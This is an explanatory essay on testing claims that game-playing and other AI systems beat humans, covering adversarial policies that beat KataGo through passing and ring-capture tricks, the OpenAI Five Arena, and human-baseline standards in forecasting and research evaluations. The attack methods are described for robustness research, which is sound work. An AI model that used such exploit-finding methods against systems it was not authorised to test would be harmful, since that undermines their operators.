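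R-NaD, the learning rule behind DeepNash, was included in the comparison and usually did worse than the general methods. Four of the nine researchers also built Ataraxos with one of the methods that did well, so they had some stake in the outcome. The team published every run and the code, and warns that other settings or longer training might change the ranking. DeepNash trained on 5.5 billion games, so a short run on a tiny board is weak evidence of how exploitable DeepNash was.

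### What this leaves unknown about Stratego

Stratego is far beyond exact calculation. The search method of Timbers and colleagues does not suit the game either, because it needs an exact probability for every possible set of hidden pieces. The published case for both Stratego programs rests on match results and on training methods that aim at equilibrium.

DeepNash's anonymous matches on Gravon were a weak search for a strategy that beats it. Sokota and colleagues point out that its opponents had no reason to look for the kinds of mistake programs make. They also did not know that its strategy was fixed, so they could not tell that it was safe to repeat a trick that had worked. DeepNash later lost at the world championship, so some opponents could beat it.

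Pim Niemeijer's 20 games against Ataraxos were a better search for a winning strategy, but a short one. During development, Sokota and colleagues noticed that the program often became easy to exploit if they let its play grow predictable too quickly. They adjusted the training to prevent this, which is reassuring but does not measure how exploitable the program remained.

Anyone can now attempt a stronger test, because the code is public. An attacker could train a network against Ataraxos without first listing all the hidden arrangements. Attacking the version without search would take much less computation, since it uses about 0.004 seconds of processor time per move, compared with 1.26 seconds for the full version. The full version might share any weakness found this way, because both versions arrange their pieces in the same way and play in a similar style. The exploitability of Ataraxos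 will remain unknown until someone makes a serious attempt.

### Thirty thousand people against OpenAI Five

People can also search for weaknesses together. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against its program OpenAI Five for four days, in an event called the Arena. The program played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It had just beaten the reigning world champions 2–0. PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn't beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot* reports that one purpose of the event was to look for exploits.

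The setting encouraged people to search for a winning strategy, because they knew they were playing a program and could come back with a new plan. A few days earlier, Irpan (2019) had predicted that someone would find a trick the program handled badly. He also expected every professional team to try, because a team that learned to win consistently would get enormous publicity and one that failed could keep quiet.

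Player.One reports 30,937 participants, including those who played alongside the program instead of against it. OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4 per cent. Humans needed 459 games to get their first win, which ONE Esports credits to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Many opponents did not search for long. The Verge Today's *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI's Dota 2 gods* reports that humans abandoned 3,140 of the games the program won. Excluding the abandoned games raises its loss rate from 0.6 to 1 per cent.

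The losses were also very unevenly spread, and only 22 teams won any games. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. If humans had a 0.6 per cent chance of winning each game, they would win all three games in a given run about once in five million tries. The four teams had clearly found repeatable ways to win.

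The scores alone don't show whether these teams used a trick of the kind Irpan predicted or were just very good. Ten wins don't give a win rate without the number of games that team lost. But the program's record against these teams is better evidence of its worst case than the 99.4 per cent figure, which mostly reflects games against people who never came close to winning.

### The rule of three

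A program that has never lost may still lose the next game. Suppose that it loses each game with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no losses in n games is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at the 95 per cent level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a program that has played 300 games without a loss probably has a loss rate below 1 per cent. It would need 3,000 such games to lower that bound to 0.1 per cent.

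If OpenAI had stopped the Arena after the first 459 games, the rule would have given an upper bound of 0.65 per cent on the program's loss rate. The final loss rate was 0.58 per cent, so the bound would have been correct for players as a whole, but it would not have predicted how often the program lost to the team that beat it ten times.

An upper bound on a program's loss rate, calculated from its past games, holds only for opponents like those it has played. Perolat and colleagues report that DeepNash won all 800 of its games against Vixen, an older Stratego program, which puts its loss rate against Vixen below about 0.4 per cent. It lost 32 per cent of its games against people at the world championship.

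Opponents also learn to exploit a program's weakness once somebody finds it. Suppose that one opponent in 10,000 knows a trick that always wins. A trial as long as the Arena, with a new opponent in every game, would have an almost 50% chance of including nobody who knows the trick. If someone then publishes it, anyone able to carry it out can beat the program, and the loss rate measured beforehand no longer applies. Researchers found a flaw of this kind in the Go program KataGo by training an opponent against it.

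## How Go programs were beaten after they surpassed humans

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned by self-play, and many professionals use it to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) developed an adversarial policy, a strategy trained to beat one particular program, to play against KataGo. The policy won more than 97 per cent of its games when KataGo was set to play far above the best human level, but human beginners could beat the policy.

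### Why KataGo counted as superhuman

Given a position, KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then follows the most promising moves several turns ahead and corrects the network's initial estimates. Researchers measure this search in visits, which are roughly the positions the program examines before each move, so one visit means no search.

Wang and colleagues had no match between KataGo and the best humans to rely on, so they estimated its strength through a chain of other programs:

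1. ELF OpenGo, an older program, had beaten four of the world's top 30 players by 20 games to 0 with 80,000 visits. They assumed that this put it at least 400 rating points above the best human, who had 3,845.
2. ELF OpenGo's final version was about 150 points stronger again, which made 4,395. KataGo's best network from 2019 was slightly stronger than that version when both searched equally.
3. KataGo's 2022 network, without search, won only 27 of 3,200 games against a comparable 2019 network with 1,600 visits, so it was about 823 points weaker. Raising the older network from 1,600 to 80,000 visits would add about 834 points more.

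The 2022 network without search therefore had a rating of about 4,395 − 823 − 834 = 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With eight search visits, its rating rose to about 3,063, which would place it among the world's top 500 players, and with 512 visits it rose to about 4,500. Wang and colleagues put the superhuman threshold at around 128 visits.

The 20–0 score, the first link in the chain, shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the win rate is at least 83 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 277 points instead of 400. Even with that smaller lead, KataGo at 512 visits would be more than 500 points above the best human. The chain also assumes that strength is transitive, and the attack would show that this assumption can fail badly. For ordinary play, however, the margin is large enough to allow for considerable error. Estimates in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng,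 McLean and colleagues, 2024) imply a rating of about 5,120 for the same network with 4,096 visits.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues let their attacker run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but not read the network's weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access. KataGo's network stayed fixed throughout, and the attacker could win only by making legal moves.

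The attacker's network was small, with about 1 million adjustable numbers compared with KataGo's 47 million, and it started from random values. It trained by playing KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. A self-play program searches ahead by assuming that its opponent would choose moves as it does. The attacker also searched ahead, but it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves. This prediction left out KataGo's search, so it underestimated KataGo, but it took little compute.

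The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version each time it was winning more than half its games, a threshold that later rose to three-quarters. By the end, it was training against the 2022 network with 131,072 visits.

#### The passing trick

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

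The first attacker took one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo passed and the attacker did too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rule in use, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the attacker's stones, so it lost. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that played without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo's.

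One objection is that two humans would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won easily. The opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained against AlphaZero relied on a similar rule. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under this type of scoring, and that they had switched off the options that make it pass as a human would. KataGo's own predictions were also wrong. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times, and after its last move it predicted a win by about 135 points on average.

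KataGo made a real mistake under the rules it was playing, but the mistake has little bearing on Go as people play it. More seriously, the attack won only 15 per cent of games when KataGo used eight visits and stopped working at about 32, so it never beat a superhuman version of the program. The first release of the study, in November 2022, contained only this attack.

The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. The passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, which otherwise played about as well as before. (The patch did create a new weakness. In some positions a player should pass because any move loses stones, and another attacker learned to steer KataGo into them.)

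### Capturing the ring

When the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, they got a very different attack. It usually goes like this:

1. The attacker builds a small group of stones that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, sometimes over more than a hundred moves.
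4. The attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which turns a hopeless position into a won one.

KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, judged that even someone who had played for only a few months might find such a move. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before it loses the ring, and often until the move before.

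Wu suspects that the network works out a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, that information would circulate, so the network would count the same empty points repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. The evidence fits this explanation without proving it. Changing a single stone to break the ring can greatly change KataGo's evaluation even when it barely affects the real state of the game. Most of the difference appears in two or three of the 256 channels in one layer of the network. Closed rings are rare in normal games, so KataGo's self-play training included few of them.

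The attacker always used 600 visits, and its results against the unpatched 2022 network were as follows:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the result at 4,096 visits puts KataGo's exploitability at about 0.95 or more, out of a maximum of 1. The attacker's win rate at 10 million visits is less precise, with a 95 per cent interval of 58 to 84 per cent, but the attacker was still clearly more likely to win. At that setting, KataGo needs over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

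Searching more helps KataGo. The researchers took ten positions in which it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The attacker partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture when it used 10 million visits, compared with 6.4 when it searched much less. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

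Training the attacker used about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent as much as KataGo, won 94 per cent of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

#### A very bad Go player

An attacker could also reach such scores by being better at Go, which would not reveal a flaw in KataGo. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by having people play against the attacker. A novice beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. They also put it on KGS, a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. It may have played slightly below its best there, because it still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, but this hardly matters when a beginner's grade is so far below KataGo's level. Strength is non-transitive here, since amateurs beat the attacker,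 the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs.

Without any retraining, the attacker also won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the attacker plays at a beginner's strength, and ELF OpenGo had earlier beaten four of the world's best professionals 20–0. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits against both the professionals and the attacker, and it had a better network against the attacker.

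### Pelrine's games

Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help during play. In the main test, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available on KGS at the time. If the two had been equally strong, Pelrine would have scored that well in about one of every 2,000 such matches.

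Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it a head start of nine stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would win practically every game against any human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each. The team's online archive, *Human games*, records 6 wins in 9 games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, but nine games are too few to show that Pelrine was the favourite.

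News reports in February 2023 treated the result as a turning point. Choi called it the first human win over AI since Lee Sedol's in 2016 in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. Engadget's headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, was accurate only in that a program had discovered the weakness.

Pelrine's games prove that the weakness is general enough for a person to understand and remember. The computer attack could not prove this, because the attacking program might have relied on exact sequences of moves or on consulting KataGo's network at every turn, and Pelrine did neither. Other players have since exploited the weakness in several more programs, including FineArt, built by the Chinese company Tencent.

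Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although KataGo had been public for three years and strong players used it constantly. Those players wanted to learn good moves and had no reason to build strange rings of stones, so their use of the program was a poor way to find this kind of flaw.

### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo to resist the ring attack by starting about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-picked positions in which the attack was under way. Five months later, the original attacker lost all 400 games against a new network using 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network using 4,096 visits. The attacker had also become more specialised, since its win rate against the old 2022 network fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

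Tseng and colleagues continued this contest and tested two other defences. They judged each defence by training a new attacker against it, because a program that beats an old attacker may have learned to counter only that one. The compute figures in the table include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the program's |
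|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% ("gift" attack) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
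| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

#### Training on known attacks

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on rings for a year, but two new attackers still beat it. One used a ring with an unusual shape inside it. The other used the "gift" attack, which exploited a newly found flaw by getting KataGo to give up two stones needlessly. KataGo would need to recapture at once, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it, so a group of enemy stones that had seemed dead survives. The gift attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

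In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the ring attacker's win rate had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games. But Tseng and colleagues took the attacker from 2023 and trained it a little longer, using less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It learned to build larger rings and won most of its games again, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

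#### Repeated rounds

The next defence automated this exchange. The researchers trained KataGo's 2022 network until it stopped improving against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved network, and ran this cycle nine times. In each defensive round, 18 per cent of the games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play, to preserve the program's normal play. The program lost only about 100 rating points in ordinary games.

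The final program could beat all the attackers it had trained against, but with 4,096 visits it still lost 59 per cent of its games to one more attacker from the same series. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers separately, which won 81 and 91 per cent of games when the program used 512 visits. They won only 4 and 5 per cent when it used 4,096, so the training had made the program harder to beat. All these attackers used some form of ring. The same reply works against every ring, so the differences hardly matter to a human, but the program had to learn each one almost afresh.

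Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Defending against any single kind of attack takes little computing, but finding new kinds takes much more, which limits how many such a defence can cover.

#### A different network

All the programs known to have this weakness apparently used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that this might be the cause, so Tseng and colleagues trained a program from scratch with a transformer, an architecture that can compare distant parts of the board directly.

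The researchers estimated that with 32,768 visits the program was about as strong as the best human ever. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other to Ryan Li, who chose an opening that had troubled early versions of KataGo. The researchers asked Li to avoid that opening in his second game against the program, which the program won. That request makes the result weaker evidence of the program's strength, and three games would not have shown much even without it.

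A retrained attacker won 78 per cent of its games against the transformer program with 65,536 visits. Training the attacker took more than four times as much compute as training the program, so this does not show that transformers are easy to attack. But the original attacker, which had never played a transformer, also won 2.5 per cent of its games when the program used 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the weakness, or at least not the only one. A commenter who had blamed convolution conceded this in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

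Pelrine also beat defended programs by hand. The transformer program was the easiest to beat, even with 65,536 visits. He needed three attempts to beat the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits by copying the attack with larger rings. Another ring attack took more than 20 attempts at only 512 visits, and the gift attack worked only when KataGo did not search. The defences made the attacks harder for both people and programs but did not stop them.

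### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to train. In April 2025 its developers released version 1.16.0, which records new kinds of training data, and a later version added support for transformers. Given the results above, switching to a transformer alone is unlikely to remove the weakness.

The most recent published win rates for a new attack are against the May 2024 network. Researchers still cite the original attack as a standard example, as in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that presents a faster way to find situations where game-playing programs fail. Nobody has shown that a current version of KataGo resists a newly trained attacker. It may do better than its predecessors, but three successive KataGo networks with this training all lost many games to new attackers, so claiming the problem is solved would require direct evidence.

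In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, again tested KataGo's strength in ordinary play in a three-game match in Seoul. He started each game with two extra stones, which gave him a lead of about 17 points. He lost the first game and won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*; 천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). His win in the second game was the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game.

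The terms favoured Shin in other ways too. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He used a long, well-studied opening sequence to fill part of the board early, so that KataGo had less room to catch up. Reports of his wins describe this kind of careful play and do not mention a ring. The reward also gave him a strong incentive to win. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts it at 250 million won, including match fees, plus a car.

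The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits Shin's two-stone handicap, which changes what the result means. Three games are too few to measure a handicap precisely, but Shin's results are what one would expect if KataGo were much stronger than him on equal terms. After the second game, he said he had hoped to win all three, but after losing the first he thought even one win would be difficult.

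### Were these programs ever superhuman?

Some people concluded that Go programs were not superhuman. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, gave the reason in its subtitle, "strong human players beat the strongest AIs". Wang and colleagues kept the word "superhuman" in their title. They distinguish the programs' average-case performance, which was excellent, from their worst-case performance, which was terrible. On this view, the attack does not refute the original claim, which was only about average strength.

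Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on which of the four meanings is used. It clearly beats most players, plays at least as well as experts, and beats the best humans in ordinary play. The ring attack is not ordinary play, because strong humans would not try it on one another; the opponent would capture the stones in the middle. The sceptics are therefore wrong if they mean that top professionals were KataGo's equals at Go. If they had been, it would be difficult to explain why Shin needed a two-stone handicap.

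KataGo can be beaten. Defenders of the word "superhuman" can fairly answer that experts never thought otherwise, since perfect play in Go is beyond any computer. But other people did confuse "superhuman" with "unbeatable", as *AI Finds A Way* did. Many people also took "superhuman" to mean that no human could win any more, and Pelrine's games disproved that for the programs of 2023.

The appeal to average strength also has a weakness, because an average depends on the opponents. Suppose one opponent in ten used the ring attack and won 90 per cent of those games, while KataGo beat everyone else. KataGo's average win rate would be 91 per cent, but it would fall to 10 per cent if every opponent used the attack.

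Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that reflects the sceptics' concern. They call a program human-robust if there is no point in its games where an ordinarily skilled human who took over for some moves would reliably and knowingly get a much better result. Someone who knows how the game will end may choose when the human takes over, but the human gets no hints. KataGo fails this test because even an amateur would see that the ring was in danger and save it.

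Meeting this standard takes more than beating the best humans in ordinary play, but much less than being unbeatable. A program could meet it and still lose to a stronger program, as long as its mistakes were too subtle for people to correct. Almost any club player would avoid the mistake KataGo makes in the ring attack, so these losses seem to count against calling it "superhuman" in a way that a loss to a better program would not.

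## What standard of evidence a capability claim should meet

People argued over whether KataGo was superhuman partly because nobody had said beforehand what would count against the claim. Testers of other AI systems often fail to do this too. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) says that many evaluations lack rigour because testers don't state clearly what they are testing before they start, and that this can lead to exaggerated claims. The seven steps below would prevent most of these problems.

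| Step | Minimum | Strong version | Claims that need the strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim and its conditions | A dated sentence naming the game, rules, time limit, program version and group of humans | Public registration before play, including what result would refute the claim and how draws and abandoned games count | The program beats the best humans |
| Name the opponents | Their number, rank, pay and preparation, and how the team found them | An outside body invites players in rank order, lists refusals and pays a bonus for each win | The program beats a whole class of people, such as "professionals" |
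| Fix the program and the number of games | A total chosen beforehand and a statement that nothing changed | A digital fingerprint published before play, and enough games to detect the smallest lead that matters | The program is slightly better |
| Report results with errors | The score against each opponent, with a confidence interval | Raw and corrected results in order, with a correction that outsiders can recompute | Any claim about a game with much luck |
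| Release the games | Every game, including those left out of the analysis | The program as well, or supervised access to it | Others will build on the result |
| Let informed opponents attack | Opponents know they face a program, can study its games and can come back | A prize for beating it and an adversarial policy trained against it, with the effort reported | The program is unbeatable, reliable or safe |
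| Word the conclusion to match | The title and press release say who lost and under what conditions | Someone outside the team checks both against the registered claim | The claim will reach the news or affect policy |

The minimum versions take almost no work, because a team mostly has to write down what it already knows. The strong versions take time and money, so the effort should depend on how many people the claim covers and on what others will do if they believe it. The minimum is enough for a claim that a new program beats most club players, but a claim that it beats every human alive needs nearly all of the strong versions, because it covers people who never played the program.

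Players' refusals to take part deserve more attention than they get. If a team invites the ten best players and only the sixth, eighth and ninth accept, it has tested the program against three strong players but none of the top five. Those five may have been busy or thought the fee too small to risk an embarrassing loss, but in either case the test doesn't show how they would have done.

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from the program's files, and any change to the files changes the code. A team that publishes the fingerprint before a match can later prove that it did not adjust the program overnight.

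Teams sometimes have good reasons to keep material private. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that transparency should apply mainly to procedures, evaluators' credentials and checks of validity, and not necessarily to test questions still in use. This makes sense for a written test, which is useless once its questions are in a model's training data. It justifies less secrecy for games, because new games can still test a system after old ones are published. Pluribus's developers kept their code private, but they could still have let an outside statistician run the luck correction.

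Among game programs, Ataraxos probably comes closest to the strong standard, though nobody has yet published a trained attack on it.

### Grading a table tennis robot

In June 2026, Sony AI announced in *What Happened After the Nature Paper* that its table tennis robot, Ace, was "capable of consistently outperforming professional players under official competition rules". The claim makes a good exercise because the page gives the score of every game.

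Ace had already had one formal test in April 2025, when, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*, it played five elite players and two professionals with licensed umpires. heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* defines "elite" as more than ten years of play and about 20 hours of training a week. Ace won three of its five matches against this group. heise online also credits it with one win in seven matches against professionals, but those seven were probably games within matches, since Sony AI dates the first win over a professional to December 2025.

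Between February and April 2026, Ace played eight more professionals over nine sessions, in matches of up to three games. The published scores add up as follows:

| Matches | Won–lost | 95% interval for win rate | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17–7 | 49% to 87% | 0.03 |
| Against women | 13–1 | 66% to 99.8% | 0.0009 |
| Against men | 4–6 | 12% to 74% | 0.83 |
| In sessions with external umpires | 7–3 | 35% to 93% | 0.17 |

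The evidence for Ace is strongest on who its opponents were. Sony AI gives each player's best world ranking, current ranking and league, which is more than most game papers offer. These details also show the main problem with the claim, which is that "professional players" combines women and men, against whom the robot had very different results. The women included Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world at the time, and Miu Hirano, ranked 31st and once fifth. The best current ranking among the men was 193rd, and Ace still lost more matches to them than it won.

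The overall p-value of 0.03 is also too low, because it treats 24 matches against eight people as 24 independent trials. If each person is counted once, Ace won most of its matches against five players, lost most against two and broke even with one. A player evenly matched with these opponents would do at least that well about 23 per cent of the time.

Ace is harder to grade on whether the program stayed fixed. Sony AI writes that it used a single neural network for all the matches, which suggests the network stayed the same. But it also says it trained the network partly on shots from internal matches against professionals, and five of the nine sessions were internal. It doesn't say whether the network, the serves or the hardware changed between February and April, or who decided how many matches to play in each session.

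The conditions were only partly "official". No external umpires attended the five internal sessions. The table lists four games with scores of 11–10 or 10–11, although international rules require a two-point lead once both players have ten. Either the matches did not require that lead or the table simplifies the scores. Top international singles matches also usually run to five or seven games, which gives a player more time to adjust.

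AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) describes a sensor system that measures the ball's spin in real time, whereas a human has to judge spin from the stroke and the flight of the ball. This difference would matter a great deal if Sony had claimed that its robot, Ace, reads the game as well as people do. It matters less to a claim about winning matches, though the rules of table tennis were not designed with such sensors in mind.

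The evidence for Ace clearly does not meet the standard of informed attack. None of the eight players had faced Ace before these sessions, and as volunteers they apparently had no prize to motivate a search for weaknesses. Only one, Shiomi, came back for another session. She won one match of four in February and neither of two in March, which is a small sign that experience did not help. After losing, Hirano suggested that men with better serves or more power could break through the robot's defence, and guessed that it would rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. Sony could test this by inviting several such men to practise against a frozen version of Ace for a month.

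The evidence supports the conclusion that Ace beat seven of eight professionals at least once, won nearly all its matches against women ranked as high as 26th, and had no demonstrated advantage over lower-ranked men. That is still a remarkable result for a robot. It differs from Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov, to which Sony AI's chief scientist compared the project, because Kasparov was the world champion.

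### When people and programs do not play each other

The rules of a game decide who won, but in most other tests, people and programs do the same tasks separately and a tester compares their scores. The people's measured performance is the human baseline. The tester can raise or lower it by choosing different people, giving them more time or summarising their scores differently.

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support many comparisons between humans and AI. It offers a checklist for designing and reporting better baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the participants, so readers of the other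 48 can't tell how long people spent on each image.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks for much of the same information that the table above lists for a game match. It says developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the test these people took and the model's.

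#### A tie between forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

A p-value of 0.935 means that the lead was only about 0.08 standard errors, so one standard error was about 3.2 points. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from a 6.5-point lead for the professionals to a 6-point lead for the bots. The bots have certainly caught up a long way, since even 6.5 is far below 20, but it is less certain that they have drawn level.

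A tester who wants to show equality should say beforehand how small a gap counts as equal, then collect enough questions for the whole interval to fit within that gap. If Metaculus set the gap at 2 points, it would need roughly ten times as many questions, even if the teams were exactly equal.

The result also depends on who is on each team. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. So the best bots together could roughly match ten professionals even though the best individual forecasters that season were human. In the Summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to both humans and bots, a bot was leading on 20 August 2026.

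In July the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar claim about its own test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains that "parity" here means that the models and superforecasters are statistically indistinguishable. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his explanation shows the weakness in the claim, since a beginner would also be statistically indistinguishable from a champion on a test with few enough questions.

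Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a different objection, which is that matching superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions reveals little about independent judgement. For these questions, ForecastBench tells forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. By 11 August it had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none could be shown to beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters who were exactly as good as the price would pass a 5 per cent test by luck. If nobody can be shown to beat the price, a program that copies it will look about as good as a superforecaster.

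The way human results are summarised can also make the test unfair to the program. A reader's comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* points out that the headline comparison was between a single model and the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members, so a model could lose to it and still outperform a typical superforecaster.

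#### The best of two or three experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models and people design experiments and draw conclusions from them. For each of eight AI research tasks, a person or model proposed experiments, and the same coding program ran them without being told whether it was working for a person or a model. Everyone had the same budget of 40 hours on one powerful processor, within 120 hours overall. The people were 24 experts with recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Oxford. They were paid to read up on the field first, but they could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret the results.

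The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the human baseline (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). It typically reached a comparable score with less than half the compute.

The baseline was the best human attempt on each task, while the model's figure was an average over six attempts, which favours the humans. If ability followed a bell curve, the best of three experts would be about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore have good evidence that the model was more efficient than a typical expert they recruited.

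The study provides much less evidence about the best researchers in the world. With 24 people and eight tasks, only about three people attempted each task. Some tasks may have had only two, and a different pair of experts might have set a very different baseline. The published interval accounts for chance variation in the tasks and the model's attempts, but not in which experts took part.

The tasks also had a fast and accurate score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring from an earlier model on four tasks, its efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. No humans attempted that version, so nobody knows whether their efficiency would have fallen less. In the transcripts, the strongest humans were better than models at measuring how much results varied by chance and ignoring improvements smaller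 than that.

The study does well on wording. Its main claim is that the model "exceeds our expert baseline", and the authors list their likely biases and the direction of each. It does worse on release because the authors keep the tasks secret so that future models cannot train on them. An outside auditor could check the tasks without publishing them.

#### When the answer key is wrong

For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations, each with an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 each. No human took the test, but the contributors estimated that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

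The researchers first thought that Astra had made several more mistakes, but when they consulted the experts, the errors turned out to be in the experts' solutions. This is some evidence that Astra calculates more accurately than the experts, who knew the problems well and still made errors that it avoided. It also shows why testing becomes harder once a system is better than the people who write the answers, since a tester who trusted the original key would have marked correct work as wrong.

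Checking the answer key only where the model disagrees with it can only raise the model's score. If the model and the expert made the same mistake, nobody would notice. A shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is a long decimal, unless both relied on the same faulty formula in the literature. The researchers could estimate how often this happens by asking other physicists to check a random sample of the answers where the model and the key agree. An independent check would be especially useful because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

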